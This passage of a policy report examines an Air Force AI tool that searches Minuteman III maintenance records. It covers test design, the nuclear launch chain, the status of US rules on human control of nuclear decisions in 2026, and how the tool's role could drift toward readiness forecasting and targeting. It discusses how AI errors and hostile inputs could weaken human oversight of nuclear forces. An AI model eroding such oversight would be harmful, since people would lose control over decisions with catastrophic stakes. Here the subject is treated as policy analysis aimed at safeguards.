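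Experts can write extra questions about the rare cases they consider most dangerous, though these won't cover problems the experts haven't thought of. The extra questions need a separate score, because adding them to the 300 would make that sample unrepresentative. If the tool answered fifty questions of one kind correctly and missed none, that would show only that its error rate on that kind is probably below about 6 percent.

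The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If 30 of the questions depend on the same match between two part numbers, they count as one test of that match, not 30. The 1 percent limit doesn't apply to hostile text, because an attacker looks for cases in which the tool fails instead of choosing them at random. Security specialists would have to test for such attacks separately.

Once the tool is in use, engineers should report every serious error they find, including those they catch before anyone acts on them. A fault that affects one question in several thousand is more likely to turn up in those reports than in any test the Air Force could afford.

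## Does the tool bring AI closer to the decision to launch?

The Air Force's notice describes no role for AI in launching or operating the missiles, and the equipment that would carry a launch order is separate from the records the tool would search. But the Air Force uses those records to judge which missiles are ready, and commanders use readiness reports in planning, so a wrong answer from the tool could have a small, indirect effect on the options officers present to a president.

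### From the president to the launch crews

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress. *Nuclear command and control* means the people, procedures and equipment through which a president would make that decision and the military would carry it out.

In an emergency, officers would connect the president to senior advisers, including the head of Strategic Command, and describe options from existing war plans. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that is always on alert, can connect the president and other leaders from the air, as the head of Global Strike Command told senators (Bussiere, 2025, in *FY26 Posture for Department of Defense Nuclear Forces*). To give an order, the president would read out a code from a card. Officers at the Pentagon's command center, or a backup, would use it to confirm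 the president's identity, not to approve the decision.

The command center would then send a short coded message to the forces. In each launch control center, the two officers on duty would compare it with sealed codes from a locked safe. If the codes matched, the officers would unlock the missiles, select the war plan and turn their launch switches together. Each squadron has five control centers and 50 silos, and normally crews in two of the five centers must turn their switches before a missile will launch, after which nobody can recall it.

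A president might have only minutes for all this, since an ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between continents. In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, an official statement of nuclear policy, the Department of Defense said it could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so. It expected to have time for "full deliberation" in the most plausible scenarios.

### Where maintenance meets the launch equipment

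Launch crews can see whether a missile is ready because equipment in the silo reports faults directly to their console. No one in the launch sequence consults a maintenance database. If a fault appears, a crew member reports it and somebody opens a work order. Information from the launch equipment therefore reaches the maintenance records, but public accounts of the AI request describe no connection in the other direction.

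Poor maintenance can still interfere with a launch. In October 2010 a squadron at F.E. Warren lost contact with its 50 missiles for nearly an hour because a circuit card in one control center was not properly seated. Officials briefed the president on the incident. The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft.

A wrong answer from the AI tool would be much more likely to leave a missile unable to launch than to cause a launch. If the tool gave an engineer the wrong part number for a communications component and nobody noticed, the missile might not receive a valid order. To cause an unauthorized launch, the wrong part would have to pass its tests after installation and defeat several independent safeguards, including the unlocking codes and the second crew.

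### Commitments to human control

In the 2022 posture review, the Pentagon promised to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes the promise broad enough to cover, for example, software that analyzes radar data to warn the president of an attack. It probably does not cover a search through repair records, which is hard to call "critical" to the president's decision.

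The review doesn't define "in the loop", so the term covers both an officer who checks each warning against separate sensor data and one who approves every warning without looking. People often accept wrong advice from AI, so having an officer in the loop offers limited protection unless the officer has the time and other evidence needed to check the warnings.

Congress requires the Pentagon to produce a posture review, but the review is policy rather than law, and a new one can replace its policies. The 2022 review superseded the 2018 review's guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023).

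On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such statement by the leaders of the United States and China. It is narrower than the Pentagon's promise because it covers only the decision, not the information behind it. It is also a political statement with no means of inspection, and Biden left office two months later. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader joint promise, also not a treaty, in language close to the posture review's.

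Congress put a similar principle into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress listed three ways AI might do so: by interfering with checks that an order is genuine, by weakening the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, or by affecting "the functionality of weapons systems".

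The last of these makes section 1638 the commitment most relevant to the Minuteman III tool. A wrong part in a device that prevents unauthorized launch could affect a safeguard even if AI had no role in any launch decision. But the section contains no penalty, and the word "should" makes it weaker than a prohibition. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the section, announced it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as a measure that "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. That goes further than the text, which sets a policy but no procedure for enforcing it.

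The act for fiscal year 2026 increased congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare.

### The prohibition that Trump rescinded

For a time the executive branch also had a firmer rule. In October 2024 Biden issued National Security Memorandum-25 with a framework of AI uses that federal agencies had to avoid. One was removing the human "in the loop" from the presidential nuclear decisions described in the posture review.

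On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump replaced that memorandum with a new one, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds the old memorandum "and associated guidance", which very probably includes the list of prohibited uses. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) drew attention to the loss of protections, though it focused mainly on civil liberties.

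The public text of Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and makes commanders accountable for their lawful use. Those rules apply to all national security AI, and a system could satisfy them without a human approving each action. Trump also ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". The annex, due by 3 September, could contain a rule on nuclear weapons.

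The same deadline applied to an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. When the memorandum appeared, Breaking Defense called the future of the directive, the department's most important policy document on AI safeguards, a "big unanswered question."

In August 2026 officials still held that humans should make launch decisions, Breaking Defense reported, so the loss of the prohibition doesn't mean that the administration wants AI to make them. But an agency that wanted to reduce the human role would now face fewer public rules against doing so.

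### A possible ban in the 2027 defense bill

Congress could replace the lost rule with a stronger one. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A bipartisan group of lawmakers sought a similar ban in 2023. Elsewhere in the draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous technology, so its members evidently see a launch ban as compatible with using AI widely for other purposes.

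The provisions mostly follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. What appears to be the text of that bill, published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026), calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight" and compliance with weapon safety rules. *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that "a human is on the switch to launch nuclear weapons". Elissa Slotkin supported those safeguards but voted against the full bill containing them.

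Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), would also ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. The committee left that ban out of its version, so software could still help planners match missiles to targets years before anyone considered a launch.

By 15 October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). No final act was known in early December. The two chambers have to agree on one text, so the ban could change or disappear.

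| Commitment | Legal force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Pentagon policy | The administration can replace it without asking Congress |
| Prohibition issued with Biden's 2024 memorandum | Binding on federal agencies | Very probably rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement | None; a political commitment | Depends on the two governments' willingness to keep it |
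| Section 1638 of the 2025 defense act | A statement of policy in law, with no penalty | Still in place; a presidential memorandum cannot repeal it |
| Ban in the Senate's 2027 bill | Would bind the Pentagon | Not known to have become law |

### Where the military already wants AI

In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command and control but must never make the decisions itself. He was speaking under the Biden administration, so the speech is evidence of the command's thinking, not of current White House policy.

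Bussiere told the Senate in May 2025 that Global Strike Command was pursuing AI-powered cyber defense for its nuclear communications, to detect and counter threats in real time. Such a system would be closer to the launch path than a maintenance search tool. It could, for instance, delay an order by mistaking a genuine message for an attack and blocking it.

AI for missile warning would be even closer to the decision to launch, because a president might order a launch in response to a warning. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked for software to combine sensor data on space and missile threats "fast enough to drive operational decisions", as Peck reported. The project, called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, is for missile defense, not for launching American missiles, but both depend on knowing quickly whether an object on a screen is a real missile.

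Congress has encouraged some of this work, describing AI in section 1638 as an opportunity to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. The Minuteman III tool is therefore much less sensitive than some other uses of AI under consideration.

### How repair records could influence a war plan

Maintenance and launch decisions are arguably not fully separate, because maintenance affects the daily count of ready missiles. Suppose the tool wrongly links a faulty batch of power supplies to ten healthy missiles. Engineers might take those missiles off alert while teams investigate, and Strategic Command would have ten fewer to plan with. If the tool instead missed ten bad power supplies, planners would count on missiles that might not work.

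AI already has some influence on readiness reports. Bussiere said that Global Strike Command uses AI to "project trends in operational status", and that it combines data on shared cloud platforms "to inform the Commander's risk assessment". This suggests that maintenance data already informs a senior commander's judgment with the help of AI, but the statement covers bombers as well as missiles and gives no example, so it's unclear how much weight the commander puts on these projections.

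Reliability estimates could have a larger effect than the daily count. Suppose planners want at least a 97 percent chance that one or more missiles will reach a certain target, and they estimate that each missile is 85 percent reliable. If failures are independent, two missiles give

1 − 0.15² ≈ 0.98

which is enough. If new data lowered the estimate to 80 percent, two missiles would give only 0.96, so planners would need a third. For 100 such targets, the plan would grow from 200 missiles to 300.

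A small error would usually make no difference. In this invented example, planners would need a third missile only if estimated reliability fell below about 83 percent, so at 85 percent an error of one percentage point would not change the number of missiles needed. Instead of adding a missile, planners could also use a submarine's warheads or accept a slightly lower chance of success. Official estimates also draw on test flights and bench tests, so an error in the repair records would have to go unnoticed when compared with both.

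War plans limit the options a president can choose from in a hurry. The government's planning guidance "directly informs" how the Pentagon develops those options, according to a passage quoted in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (Mount and Kristensen, 2024). A maintenance tool would affect those options only through several judgments, each made by people who could question it.

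In the 2026 defense act, Congress also permanently required the Air Force to deploy at least 400 ICBMs and keep at least 450 launch facilities, according to FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The Senate committee's 2027 bill would reinforce the minimum of 400 and an existing ban on lowering the missiles' alert level, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) explains. These laws give officials a reason to welcome the tool's answer if it keeps a doubtful missile in the count and to check it more closely if it removes one. Officials would have the same reason without AI, but a high-confidence answer from software could make keeping the missile easier to defend.

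Most people who raised these concerns were talking about nuclear AI in general. Gillibrand's bill addresses targeting, the posture review covers information for the president, and section 1638 applies to all AI that could affect nuclear safeguards. Breaking Defense quotes no critic who applies the argument to the Minuteman III tool.

### Would better records make the judgments safer?

The people who report readiness already work from poor data, such as the incomplete supply records that inspectors found in 2014. An engineer who uses the tool to find a missing repair record may give commanders a more accurate report. On this view, better evidence reduces the risk of a bad nuclear decision, even if AI does some of the searching.

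That is a good argument for a tool that passes its tests, but a weaker one for an untested tool. Human errors tend to be scattered, while a single wrong match in the software could affect answers about all three missile wings. Commanders could limit the damage by requiring an inspection or a second source before they change the status of several missiles on the tool's advice.

Software in a nuclear weapon system also has to pass nuclear certification, so developers could not simply connect a search page at Hill to a launch console. But because the search page is separate from the weapon system, it would probably never go through that certification, even if its answers influenced readiness reports. The program office's acceptance test might be its only serious examination.

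Some supporters of human control accept AI in more sensitive roles than maintenance. Encode accepts it in early warning and communications as long as people keep authority over the use of nuclear weapons, so a maintenance tool would easily meet its standard. Gillibrand's bill is stricter and would exclude AI from targeting, but a tool that only finds repair records would not break that rule.

### From finding records to recommending missiles

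The tool would become harder to keep separate from the decision to launch if the Air Force gave it new jobs. The notice already mentions possibly extending it to secret data, which could let it forecast how many missiles would be ready next month. Planners might then use it to identify the most reliable missiles, and later to recommend missiles for particular targets. At that point the tool would be part of nuclear targeting, though each step would have looked like a modest improvement on the last.

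Each step would require somebody to grant access and approve the new use. That offers some reassurance to anyone worried about the tool's role expanding, but a program office might give the approval routinely. The memorandum that Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* makes the military chain of command, not an outside regulator, accountable for AI. If the Air Force added a new task to an existing contract, the public might never hear of it.

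Current policy also favors reuse. Under the White House memorandum, AI built or customized for national security should "support multiple missions where possible". Lawfare reported that Hegseth has promised "the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network" in the department. But the memorandum also requires that an AI system suit its intended use and pass tests, so officials couldn't properly treat a tool's success in finding work orders as proof that it can forecast readiness.

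A supplier could not easily prevent an extension either. The memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can stop the government from using an AI system its personnel depend on. It also tells them, subject to limited waivers, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. After the dispute over Claude, a company that wanted to keep its model out of nuclear planning would have reason to expect conflict with the government.

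Independent testing might not catch the problem. The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that AI and autonomous systems covered by the bill work as expected, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover a maintenance tool.

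The program office could address much of this in the contract. It could list the uses that need a new test and a senior official's written approval, starting with readiness forecasts and any transfer of data to war planners. It could also require the tool to log who receives each answer, so an auditor could see when planners began using it.
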